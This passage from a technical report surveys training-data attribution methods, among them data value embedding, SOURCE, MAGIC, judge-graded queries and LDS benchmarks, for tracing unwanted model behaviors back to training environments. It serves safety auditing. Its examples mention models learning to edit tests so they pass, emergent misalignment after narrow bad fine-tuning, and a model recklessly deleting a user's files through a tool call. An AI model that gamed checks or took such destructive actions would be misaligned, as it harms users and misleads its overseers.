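The first-order score instead gives the first environment its full 0.2 and assigns the lost 0.08 to the environment that supplied the next step, as −0.08. The total, 0.12, matches the actual change. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) says that scores of this kind measure how gradients align at each point of the run but omit how earlier changes carry through later steps. The leave-one-out effects are 0.12 for the first environment and −0.08 for the second. They add up to 0.04, not 0.12, so an investigator can't check them against the total change between the first and last checkpoints.

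The first-order score is better for finding a faulty grader, because the grader was faulty whether or not later training compensated for it. The leave-one-out effect is more relevant to what the finished model learned from a particular step.

### Data value embedding

Data value embedding, the method by Wang, Song and colleagues, calculates the right-hand part of this formula for every training example, which is the example's original contribution multiplied by all the later factors. This calculation doesn't use the query gradient, so nobody has to know the behavior in advance. Once someone has noticed the behavior, they compute its gradient at the final model and take the dot product with each stored embedding.

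Full Hessian matrices are far too large to store, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from the gradients of individual training examples. They take the outer product of each example's gradient with itself and use the sum over the batch as H. They can then calculate the embeddings from the stored gradients alone, working backward from the end of the run.

Suppose training ends with two steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The first uses an example with gradient (2, 1) and the second an example with gradient (2, 0), where each gradient points in the direction that makes its example more likely. No training follows the second example, so its embedding equals its contribution, (0.2, 0). The first example contributed (0.2, 0.1), but the dot product of its gradient with the later one is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4. The method therefore subtracts 0.1 × 4 times the later embedding, or (0.08, 0), which leaves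 the first example with an embedding of (0.12, 0.1). Its effect has shrunk along the direction that the later example also trained and is unchanged along the other.

In a longer run, the method subtracts a term like this for each later example. A running matrix summarizes all the later examples, so the method doesn't have to compare every pair. To keep this matrix small, Wang and colleagues use projected gradients and treat each layer separately, which assumes that layers don't interact. They can also divide the run into segments, process them in parallel and combine the results. This gives each example's influence on intermediate checkpoints as well as on the final model.

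The recursion lowers an early example's influence most when later examples are similar to it. Wang and colleagues describe a text on quantum computing that loses influence if many similar texts follow but keeps it if there are few others. Likewise, if two environments both reward editing tests, the later one would tend to have the larger embedding, even though the earlier one may have introduced the behavior.

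### How well the embeddings work

To check the embeddings, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using plain gradient steps. They then retrained it without each of 100 training images and found a high rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. Predictions from the influence function, which uses only the final model, had almost no correlation with the actual effects. In a small convolutional network, the embeddings' correlation was 0.82 when an image was missing from the last pass through the data and 0.68 when it was missing from all passes. The first network's test used full gradients, so it doesn't show how much compression would reduce accuracy.

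To test efficiency in a larger experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile. They kept 1,024 numbers per linear layer for each text, which took up 171 gigabytes, about the same as LoGra. The embedding calculation processed 668 texts per second, compared with 42 for LoGra. Much of the difference is because LoGra went through the data again with the final model, while data value embedding used gradients saved during training. The speed comparison appears to leave out the time needed to save those gradients, but the researchers expect the saving to overlap with training.

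They also used this run to see when training data had the most influence on the final model. The influence was very high at the start, dropped for a long period, and then rose gradually toward the end. Selecting training data carefully only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 gave 96% of the benefit of selecting it throughout. That is indirect evidence that the embeddings contain real information about timing. But the late rise didn't appear when they continued training an already trained GPT-2 on the Pile. Reinforcement learning also starts with a trained model, so a developer shouldn't rely on this pattern to decide which steps to log.

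Wang and colleagues show that the error of the underlying approximation stays bounded however long training lasts, but only if the learning rate and curvature both decline in a particular way. They also suggest estimating a source's influence by adding up the embeddings of all its texts, which a gradient log would require. They warn that this estimate may become less accurate for large groups because it assumes small changes to the model. That assumption does not hold when an environment is left out of 5,000 steps.

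### Data value embedding with Adam

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with AdamW, but their recursion uses plain gradient steps as a proxy, a limitation they acknowledge. This can give a badly wrong estimate of how quickly an early change fades. With a learning rate of one millionth and a curvature of 4, a plain step reduces a change by only 0.0004%. Adam divides the step by √v, so if √v is 0.00001, the step is 100,000 times as large and the reduction becomes 40%. This calculation still leaves out momentum and changes in v.

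Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using the proxy. They developed AdamW-influence, a version of the recursion that treats the missing example as a change to the gradient, then follows the effects on the parameters and both running averages through the later steps. They tested this version and the plain one against models retrained without individual examples. All models were trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

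| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain-step recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
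| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Accounting for Adam improved the predictions in every case and roughly doubled the correlation for both language models, but the predictions were still unreliable at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues explain that each step adds an error that grows with the step's size, and these errors accumulate until the end of training, so predictions were worse for examples from early in the run. Reinforcement learning often uses a low learning rate, which should help, but a long run gives the errors many steps to build up. Even at a rate of 0.000002, AdamW-influence had a correlation of only 0.342 on Llama.

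They also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On their small networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the predicted parameter change. If that held for larger models, an investigator could use the estimates to identify scores from early in the run that are too uncertain to rely on.

### Why environment sums aren't enough

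An environment's embedding is easy to calculate from its summed gradient once the later factors (I − ηH) are known, because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results. But the summed gradient isn't enough to estimate H, which requires the gradient of every individual example.

Suppose two rollouts have gradients of 2 and −2 for one parameter. The estimated curvature is 2² + (−2)² = 8, but squaring the sum of the gradients gives 0. If the gradients are instead 1 and 1, the estimated curvature is 2, but squaring their sum gives 4. Using the sum can therefore make the curvature look too small or too large, and this can't be corrected later.

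A trainer that stores only one vector per environment could also store the curvature estimate for each step. If the vectors have 1,024 numbers for each of 124 weight matrices, the estimates would need about 260 megabytes per step, or 1.3 terabytes for 5,000 steps. Storing one vector of the same size per rollout needs 650 gigabytes in a run with 512 rollouts per step, so it uses less storage and keeps more information. The trainer could instead sum the curvature estimates over every 50 steps, which would reduce their total to 26 gigabytes but treat the curvature as constant over each 50-step period.

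### Curvature in reinforcement learning

The curvature estimate has a further problem in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues derive it for cross-entropy, the usual supervised loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token. The Hessian of this loss is the outer product of the gradient with itself minus a second term, which they assume is negligible. In reinforcement learning, each log-probability is also multiplied by an advantage, which can be negative.

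Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, and its only parameter, x, is the log-odds of the first answer. A small increase in x raises the first answer's log-probability by half that increase and lowers the second's by the same amount, so the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. In supervised training on one copy of each answer, the estimated curvature is 0.5² + (−0.5)² = 0.5, which equals the true curvature.

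Now suppose the first answer gets an advantage of 1 and the second an advantage of −1. The trainer increases the difference between the first answer's log-probability and the second's, which equals x. This objective is linear in x, so its true curvature is zero. But the gradients multiplied by their advantages are both 0.5, so the estimate is still 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the recursion would shrink an earlier change by 5%, although the actual step leaves it unchanged.

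The error arises because squaring removes the sign of the advantage. When the same derivation includes the advantage, it multiplies each rollout's table by the advantage itself, not its square. In the example, this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, the correct answer. An investigator can compute this version if the log stores each rollout's gradient and advantage separately. It may still be inaccurate, because the neglected term may be larger in real models and the probability ratios and clipping in PPO and GRPO also change the curvature. Negative values also create factors greater than 1, which can make errors grow from step to step.

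The experiments with data value embedding and AdamW-influence all used supervised training. Until someone compares the recursion with retraining under GRPO, an investigator should treat the first-order scores as the main result of a gradient log and the embeddings as a supplement.

### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which simplifies the long product by dividing the run into a few segments. Within each segment, it treats the gradients and Hessians as stationary, meaning their averages stay the same from step to step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also assumes the gradients and Hessians vary independently of each other.

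These assumptions replace thousands of matrix multiplications with a short formula. Suppose an environment pushes one parameter by 0.1 at every step of a long segment, and the curvature and learning rate again shrink earlier changes by a factor of 0.6 per step. At the end of the segment, the last push is still 0.1, the one before it is 0.06, the one before that is 0.036, and so on, for a sum that approaches 0.25. In a direction with no curvature, the pushes add up to 100 after 1,000 steps. The influence function corresponds to the first case, where training has lasted long enough for the sum to settle. SOURCE can also handle directions that are still changing, which probably explains why it does especially well on models that haven't converged or that trained in several stages.

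The original implementation estimates curvature with EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature from two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its output derivatives. EleutherAI's Bergson library estimates curvature this way at each checkpoint the user selects. A developer therefore has to save a few checkpoints and the training data, but doesn't need a gradient log. For reinforcement learning, the data would include every rollout with its final advantage and token log-probabilities.

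The assumption of stationary gradients seems doubtful for many environments. For example, an environment provides no learning signal once the model solves all its tasks. If a model discovers a trick halfway through a segment, SOURCE would average the gradients from before and after the discovery. Shorter segments reduce this problem but require more checkpoints and curvature estimates.

### MAGIC

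*MAGIC* (2025) avoids estimating curvature. It gives each training example a weight, normally 1, and treats the final model's behavior as a function of these weights. The derivative with respect to one weight shows how the behavior would change if that example counted slightly more or less. Researchers call this derivative a metagradient because it is taken through the entire training process.

The Bergson library's documentation page *MAGIC Attribution* describes a three-stage calculation. The program trains the model while saving checkpoints, computes the query gradient at the end, and works backward through every training step to find each example's effect. It also differentiates through the optimizer's updates, so it accounts for Adam's momentum and rescaling without any special approximation.

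The backward calculation needs the model and optimizer state from every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each state takes 96 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 5,000 of them would take 480 terabytes. An algorithm called REPLAY saves only a few states and recreates the rest. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose data for imitation learning, explains that REPLAY repeats the updates from the most recent saved checkpoint up to the step it needs.

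For a run of T steps, REPLAY takes T + T log T training steps and keeps about log T states in memory. If the logarithm is to base 2, a 5,000-step run requires about 66,000 training steps. EleutherAI offers an alternative that saves about √T states and needs computing time proportional to T. For 5,000 steps, this means 71 states, or 6.8 terabytes. (The documentation gives a less favorable figure for the computing time, proportional to T√T.)

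Each new query requires another backward pass through the run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that computing a metagradient takes roughly as much compute as training itself. But the result covers every training example, so an investigator can add up the values for any environment or group of environments without more computation. Answering a new query from a gradient log takes much less compute, so a log is better suited to exploring many possible measures of a behavior.

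MAGIC computes the exact derivative for a tiny change in an example's weight, then uses a linear approximation to predict what would happen if the weight fell to zero. This worked far better than SOURCE in supervised tests, but removing a whole environment from a long run could change the model far too much for that approximation to be accurate.

According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), MAGIC also requires training to be iterative, smooth and deterministic, so that the result depends only on the weights of the data. EleutherAI describes MAGIC as sensitive to a small constant that Adam adds under the square root, which a developer would have to choose before the run. Clipping in PPO and GRPO isn't smooth, because a token's gradient drops abruptly to zero at the clipping limit. MAGIC can't differentiate through the random sampling of rollouts either, so it would have to treat the saved rollouts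 as fixed data.

Within those limits, a developer who saved the rollouts, their order, the optimizer states and the exact training code could in principle apply MAGIC to a reinforcement-learning run. Replaying the run would take less time than the original, since the model wouldn't need to generate or score rollouts.

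## How is a behavior found later turned into a query on the record?

A gradient log records how each environment moved the parameters, but not which behaviors are unwanted. An investigator has to specify the unwanted behavior as a query gradient, usually starting from a handful of transcripts. How the investigator builds that gradient can change which environments rank highest, even if the log is perfect.

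### From transcripts to scores

To trace a habit like the goblin metaphors, an investigator with a gradient log would go through these steps:

1. Collect responses that contain the creature words, together with the prompts and settings that produced them.
2. Choose a number f that measures the habit and changes smoothly with the parameters.
3. Compute the gradient of f at each saved checkpoint.
4. Apply Adam's rescaling if the log contains raw gradients, then project each query gradient in the same way as the logged vectors.
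5. For every training step, take the dot product of each environment's stored vector with the query from the nearest checkpoint, and multiply it by that step's learning rate and clipping factor.
6. Add up the results for each environment.

The log-probability of "goblin" at a point where the model wrote it can serve as f because it changes smoothly with the parameters. A count of goblins in the model's responses wouldn't work. If the random choices in sampling stay the same, a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes which words come out, so the gradient of the count is zero nearly everywhere.

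One response is a weak basis for a query because its gradient reflects its topic and wording as well as the behavior. EleutherAI's Bergson library can average or add up the gradients of many responses, but responses with large gradients will dominate the result. The investigator can prevent this by scaling each gradient to length 1 before averaging, though the scores will then no longer add up to the change in f. Scoring each response separately shows whether the ranking depends on only one or two responses, which would make it unreliable.

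### Log-probabilities and matched texts

The simplest measure is the log-probability of the offending text, but much of what makes a response likely is unrelated to the behavior being traced. For example, dangerous medical advice is also English prose in the model's usual style, so any environment that trains the model to write such prose can raise the log-probability of the advice.

The investigator can remove much of this shared part by subtracting the log-probability of a matched text:

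f = log p(text with the behavior) − log p(text without it)

Suppose raising the first of two parameters makes fluent advice of any kind more likely, and raising the second makes dangerous advice more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is (5, 2) for a dangerous answer and (5, −1) for a safe answer to the same question. A customer-service environment with a sound grader contributed (0.1, 0), and a health environment with a faulty grader contributed (0, 0.1). The last row of the table uses a judge's grades, as explained below.

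| Measure | Query gradient | Customer service | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the dangerous answer | (5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dangerous answer minus safe answer | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average grade from a judge | (0, 4.5) | 0 | 0.45 |

By the log-probability alone, the harmless customer-service environment looks more responsible. The arithmetic is correct, because that environment really did make the dangerous answer more likely, but it made the safe answer more likely by the same amount. The other two measures point to the faulty grader. (Each row has its own units, so only comparisons within a row make sense.)

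Matched texts are easy to make for the goblin habit, because the investigator can compare the probabilities of "goblin" and "bug" after the same opening words. They are harder to make for flattery, because a sober version of a flattering answer differs in many places. If the investigator writes the sober version by hand, the difference in scores may mostly measure whether a text sounds like the model, so it is better to have the same model write both. The difference also rises if an environment makes the sober text less likely without making the flattering one more likely, so the investigator should look at each score separately too. Text that the model wrote in its original context may score differently from a made-up example.

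Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, use a similar contrast with activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They calculate activation differences for test prompts and for the pairs of responses in preference training data, rank the pairs by cosine similarity, and check the result by retraining on modified data. In the training data of the language model OLMo 2, this revealed a harmful behavior they call distractor-triggered compliance. A developer can't run this query on a gradient log, which contains no activations, but could run it alongside the log if they have kept the transcripts.

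### Responses graded by a judge

Behaviors such as recklessness have no fixed wording, but a second language model can often recognize them. Bergson's recipe is to sample several responses to prompts that tend to bring out the behavior, have the second model grade how strongly each response shows it, and use the grades as rewards in a GRPO loss. The gradient of that loss provides the query.

The quantity behind this recipe is the average grade of the model's responses. When the parameters change, the grade of a given response stays the same and only its probability changes, so nobody has to compute a gradient through the judge. For each prompt, the gradient of the average grade is approximately the average, over the sampled responses, of

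(grade − average grade for the prompt) × gradient of the response's log-probability

A GRPO trainer would make this same calculation to teach the model the behavior on purpose, so the influence score measures how far an environment's updates moved the model in the direction that deliberate training would move it.

In the table, the judge scored the dangerous answer 8 and the safe answer 2. The average is 5, so the weights are 3 and −3, and the shared part of the two gradients cancels. With ten responses per prompt, subtracting the average only shrinks the expected gradient by 10% and doesn't change its direction. Bergson uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the spread of rewards. Omitting it seems right for a query, because the division can exaggerate trivial differences between grades.

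The recipe can fail at checkpoints from before the behavior appeared. If every response at such a checkpoint gets the same low grade, all the weights are zero and so is the query gradient, even though training may already have been moving the model toward the behavior. The same problem occurs with rare behaviors. If one response in a thousand shows the behavior, a sample of ten will include such a response only about 1% of the time.

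To avoid this, the investigator can keep the final model's responses and their weights, and compute gradients on those same responses at every checkpoint. The measure is then a weighted sum of log-probabilities, which is defined throughout the run and can be used to check the total of the scores, but an early model might hardly ever have written those responses.

### Tracing emergent misalignment

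Researchers have tried judge-graded queries on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to EleutherAI, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) used Bergson to trace misaligned responses to the training data that caused them. Filtering the data by the resulting attribution scores reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, and sometimes more.

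In a later study from the same organization, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment in detail. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using supervised training of a LoRA adapter, and did the same with bad advice about cars and education. They then asked the trained model 44 questions, sampled ten responses to each, and had another model grade the responses from 0 to 9, counting those below 3 as misaligned. They used the centered grades as the weights of the query and compared the query with each training example's gradient, once by cosine similarity after a random projection and once with EK-FAC's curvature correction.

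They tested the scores by removing a fifth of the training data and retraining 12 times, with different starting values and data orders. The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned responses about 45% of the time. Removing the highest-scoring fifth reduced this to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate to about 47%.

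The difference was greater when the researchers trained on only 5% of the data. The misalignment rate was as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on which 5% they selected. They also sorted the examples by score, divided them into tenths and trained on each tenth separately. The top tenth produced a rate about 20 percentage points above that of random data, and the bottom tenth about 20 points below. Rates generally rose with the scores in between, so the ranking was informative in the middle too. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise found that examples of the same kind of bad data could differ in how strongly they raised an unwanted trait.

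Cosine similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, which is encouraging for a gradient log because cosine similarity needs no curvature estimate. A query built from half of the questions also worked as well as one built from all of them, although the test set included the questions in the query. But cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients, so it doesn't estimate how much an example moved the model. Paulo and colleagues also used only the final checkpoint. They removed individual examples from a dataset in which every example was bad, which is a different task from tracing an environment in a mixed reinforcement-learning run.

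The scores also depended on the model. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. In the career and education datasets, the rankings from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while those from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A developer who logs gradients only for a small stand-in model may therefore get a misleading ranking for the large one.

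Milder habits seem much harder to trace. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that no standard attribution method, including EK-FAC, beat random filtering for most targets, which included bold formatting, political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the documents did not reduce the model's use of the phrase. An environment's score adds up many small effects, so it might reveal a cause that is too diffuse for filtering by document, though this is only a hope so far.

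### When a few tokens carry the evidence

Even with a good query, the scores can miss the text that taught the model something. Yu and colleagues built their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which includes the tests with invented facts, to find out when this happens. They varied one property of the training data at a time.

In one task, each fact was that an invented function always returns the same invented value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles such as tutorials, test files and reference pages. The test question used a phrasing that the researchers had banned from those documents. In some versions, they added distractors, which copied the question's phrasing and ended in the same answer but were about a different function. In the other task, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues. For example, luggage might go to one queue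 if it was torn, whatever its other properties.

The researchers measured recall, the share of the N documents supporting a fact that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to less than 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient method stayed below 0.35. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the rules task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. The number of different facts affected recall much less than the number of documents about each one.

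Keyword search did well throughout because the function names and deciding properties were distinctive words, so an investigator who has the transcripts should try it before computing any gradients.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The log-odds of that token are log p − log(1 − p), and their gradient is related to the gradient of log p by

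gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds

The training gradient is half as long as the log-odds gradient at p = 0.5, but only a hundredth as long at p = 0.99. Once a model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient, so less relevant tokens determine the score. This probably helps explain why recall fell with repetition, since a model that has read a fact 50 times is likely to predict it confidently.

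Computing the training documents' gradients with the log-odds removes this factor. This change, combined with scoring each document only by its top tokens, raised average recall for six methods, by amounts ranging from 35 percentage points (TrackStar, another gradient method) to 72 (plain dot products). In one case from the rules task, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the objects and ranked a correct document 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

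The researchers also ran a retraining test on an existing fact-tracing benchmark. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy dropped. With the log-odds, the drop caused by TRAK's selection grew from 8% to 40%. With both changes, the drop grew from 7% to 23% for plain dot products and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Restricting the score to the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so the evidence was probably less concentrated than in the invented documents.

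Behaviors can depend on a few tokens too. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on medical advice, and measured how much the fine-tuning raised the likelihood of each response token. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total. When they retrained with the high-scoring tokens excluded from the loss, misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while excluding an equal number of random tokens changed nothing. In Llama, the high-scoring tokens tended to express unwarranted certainty rather than medical content.

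### What a log of sums can't adopt

The investigator can choose the query's tokens and loss at any time, because the query isn't part of the log. The choice of loss matters when a behavior has become very likely. If training raises the probability of a bad token from 0.5 to 0.9, then from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-probability rises by 0.59 and then by only 0.10, so the environments responsible for the later rise get little credit. A query based on log-odds avoids this problem, because the log-odds rise by 2.2 and then by 2.4.

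The changes that Yu and colleagues made to the training documents' gradients can't always be made later. If a log contains only one sum per rollout or environment, nobody can convert it to log-odds gradients. For example, suppose a rollout has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. If their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), their log-odds gradients add up to (2, 1). If their gradients are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0), their log-odds gradients add up to (2.98, 0.02). The ordinary gradients add up to (1, 0.01) in both cases, so a log that contains only this sum and the token probabilities can't distinguish them, because it doesn't show how much of the sum came from each token.

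A trainer could store a second sum made with log-odds gradients, which would double the storage. That sum would help find relevant rollouts but wouldn't measure influence, because the real update includes the factor 1 − p. Choosing the top tokens requires a vector for every token rather than any kind of sum, because which tokens score highest depends on the query.

Recomputing token gradients for a shortlist of suspicious rollouts, as suggested earlier, works only if the right rollouts make the shortlist, and a document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 would not. This problem might be less severe for a log than for the methods in the benchmark, because a log contains gradients from while the model was still learning. Most of the benchmark's methods compute gradients after training, when the model already knows the facts. However, TracIn also did poorly, although it used eight checkpoints from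 throughout training. The benchmark covers only supervised training on a single task with one-token answers, so it is unclear how severe the effect would be for long rollouts from many environments.

### Environments with the same output format

Two texts can also have similar gradients simply because they share a format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying task and format independently. The study took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, mathematics, science and code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. Two formats asked for a binary judgment such as true or false, four used different labels for multiple-choice options, and one used JSON, a structured data format. This gave 35 datasets, with 64 examples from each.

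They computed the gradient of each answer, compressed it with CountSketch to 16,384 numbers, and compared datasets by the average cosine between their examples. Noisy gradients make this average too low, so they divided it by a measure of how similar the examples within each dataset were. If the average cosine is 0.2 within each of two datasets and 0.08 between them, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

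Different benchmarks in the same format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while the same benchmark in different kinds of format had one of about zero, no higher than for datasets with nothing in common. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining through later training.

Kim and colleagues also examined the published selections of LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to choose training data for a target task. For a multiple-choice test, LESS had selected examples with lettered answers at 3.7 times their share of the available data. For a reasoning test, it had selected worked-out reasoning at 2.4 times its share. The selections may still have been good, because practice in the right format often improves test scores, as the researchers acknowledge. Format may also matter less in a long rollout,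 since the answer in most of their formats was just a word or a label, which leaves little room for content to affect the gradient.

It could still distort a search for the responsible environment. Suppose a model deletes a user's files through a tool call written in JSON, and the investigator uses the log-probability of the whole call as f. Every environment that trained the model to write JSON tool calls could then score highly, while an environment that taught the same recklessness in plain prose might score close to zero.

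GRPO may reduce the first of these errors, because the push toward a format that all of a prompt's rollouts share mostly cancels out. It won't cancel out if the grader fails rollouts with malformed JSON, because the format then determines the reward. Contrasting a harmful call with a harmless one in the same format also removes much of the shared part from the query, as does centering judge grades within each prompt.

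These contrasts don't help find the environment that taught recklessness in prose. To find it, the investigator would have to express the behavior in several formats, such as a tool call, a shell command and a written recommendation, and run a separate query for each. An environment that ranks high in all of them is more likely to have taught the behavior than one that ranks high only in its own format. A control query built from harmless tool calls would show how much of a score is due to format alone.

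## How accurate have such attributions been when tested?

Most tests of attribution methods use supervised training, because researchers can repeat a supervised run with the same data in the same order and change only what they want to test. In reinforcement learning, any change to the model also changes the rollouts it produces. This makes testing harder, and researchers have published far fewer results.

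### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. To calculate it, researchers retrain a model many times, leaving out a different random part of the training data each time. For each retrained model, they add up the influence scores of the omitted examples to predict how much a query, such as the loss on a held-out text, will change. They then measure the query on every retrained model, compute the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, and average it over many queries.

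Suppose a method ranks five retrained models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by predicted loss, and their actual ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

EleutherAI's *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k*, a published set of models for one such test, illustrates the work involved. It contains a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on about 8,000 pieces of text and 100 others retrained from scratch, each without a random 1% of the pieces. The queries are 50 held-out pieces.

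The LDS does not measure whether a method gets the size of the effects right, so a method that overestimates every effect tenfold gets the same score as one that estimates them correctly. It also tests how well a method predicts the effects of removing training data, whereas the first-order sum from a gradient log estimates how each environment changed the model in the actual run.

### Results for GPT-2

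The October 2026 release of Bergson, EleutherAI's attribution library, came with a leaderboard of attribution methods, tested on GPT-2 fine-tuned for four passes through WikiText. The table's last column shows how much the loss on a query rose when the researchers retrained without the 1% of the data that a method ranked highest, compared with removing data at random.

| Method | LDS | Rise in query loss |
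|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.931 | 0.100 |
| EK-FAC with a refinement called ASTRA | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| SOURCE | 0.473 | 0.071 |
| EK-FAC | 0.454 | 0.070 |
| TrackStar, without optimizer rescaling | 0.276 | 0.045 |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.156 | 0.021 |
| TRAK, using eight models | 0.138 | 0.032 |

MAGIC's score shows that the effects of removing data were highly predictable in this experiment. The other methods' lower scores must come mostly from their approximations, since noise in the retraining would have lowered MAGIC's score too.

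Gradient cosine similarity is the closest of these methods to a gradient log's dot product, and its LDS is only 0.156. The comparison isn't exact, because cosine similarity ignores gradient lengths and the gradients all come from one checkpoint, while a log has gradients from every step. The leaderboard gives no LDS for the full step-by-step sum, so it is unclear how much those extra gradients would help. TRAK's score is too close to cosine similarity's to say which is better.

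BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It uses no information about the model, yet it beat cosine similarity on both measures, and the texts it ranked highest raised the query loss three times as much. Keyword search also did well on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. TrackStar had a higher LDS than BM25, but its highest-ranked texts raised the query loss less. This suggests that TrackStar ordered the whole dataset better, while BM25 was better at finding the most important texts. The LDS seems more relevant for environments, because an environment's score includes many rollouts with small effects.

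When the training loss left out the 1% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest, the query loss rose by 1.375, about 14 times as much as when whole texts were removed. With tokens ranked by cosine similarity instead, the rise was 0.217. This fits the earlier evidence that a few tokens can matter far more than the rest of a text.

In its June 2026 paper on Bergson, EleutherAI reported different LDS figures for GPT-2 on WikiText: 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. That test used 400 retrained models, 50 queries and a batch size of 64. EleutherAI doesn't explain the change. Noisier retraining can't fully explain it, because that would have lowered every score, and MAGIC's rose. Different settings may have played a part, since EleutherAI warns that EK-FAC and similar methods can score poorly in very small models when a constant in their curvature estimate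 is untuned. It is therefore safer to compare methods within one test than across tests.

The ranking of methods also depends on the task. *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that covers data selection, filtering for toxicity and bias, and tracing facts, found that no method was best on every task and that simpler baselines were competitive.

### Why the effects of examples may not add up

An environment's influence score is a sum over thousands of rollouts, many of which teach similar things. Even if each rollout's score accurately predicts the effect of removing that rollout alone, the sum can poorly predict the effect of removing them all.

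Suppose the log-odds of a bad response start at 0, so its probability is 50%, and environments A and B each raise the log-odds by 2. The finished model then gives the response a probability of 98%. Removing either environment alone would lower this to 88%, a drop of 10 percentage points. Removing both would lower it to 50%, a drop of 48 points, although the two separate drops add up to only 20. A first-order estimate from the finished model is even less accurate, predicting a drop of just 7 points for removing both, because small changes in the log-odds barely affect a probability that is already close to 100%.

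The step-by-step sum from a gradient log avoids this error for the actual run. If A trained first, it gets 38 points and B gets 10, which adds up to the full 48. But removing A alone would not lower the probability by 38 points, because B would still raise it to 88%.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for groups. If removing a group would move the parameters by δ, they estimate the change in the measure f as

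q · δ + ½ δ · (H δ)

where q and H are the gradient and Hessian of f at the finished model. The second term contains an interaction for every pair of examples in the group. In the example above, it raises the estimated drop from 7 to 21 points, which is better but still less than half the true figure. Removing an entire environment can change a model too much for even a second-order estimate.

The researchers tested the correction on six combinations of datasets and small models, ranging from logistic regression to the image classifier ResNet-9. They chose groups of similar examples, retrained without each group, and compared the predictions with the actual changes in test loss. The rank correlation for ordinary summed scores ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the hardest combinations. The correction raised the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67. TRAK and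 TracIn did about as well as the ordinary sums.

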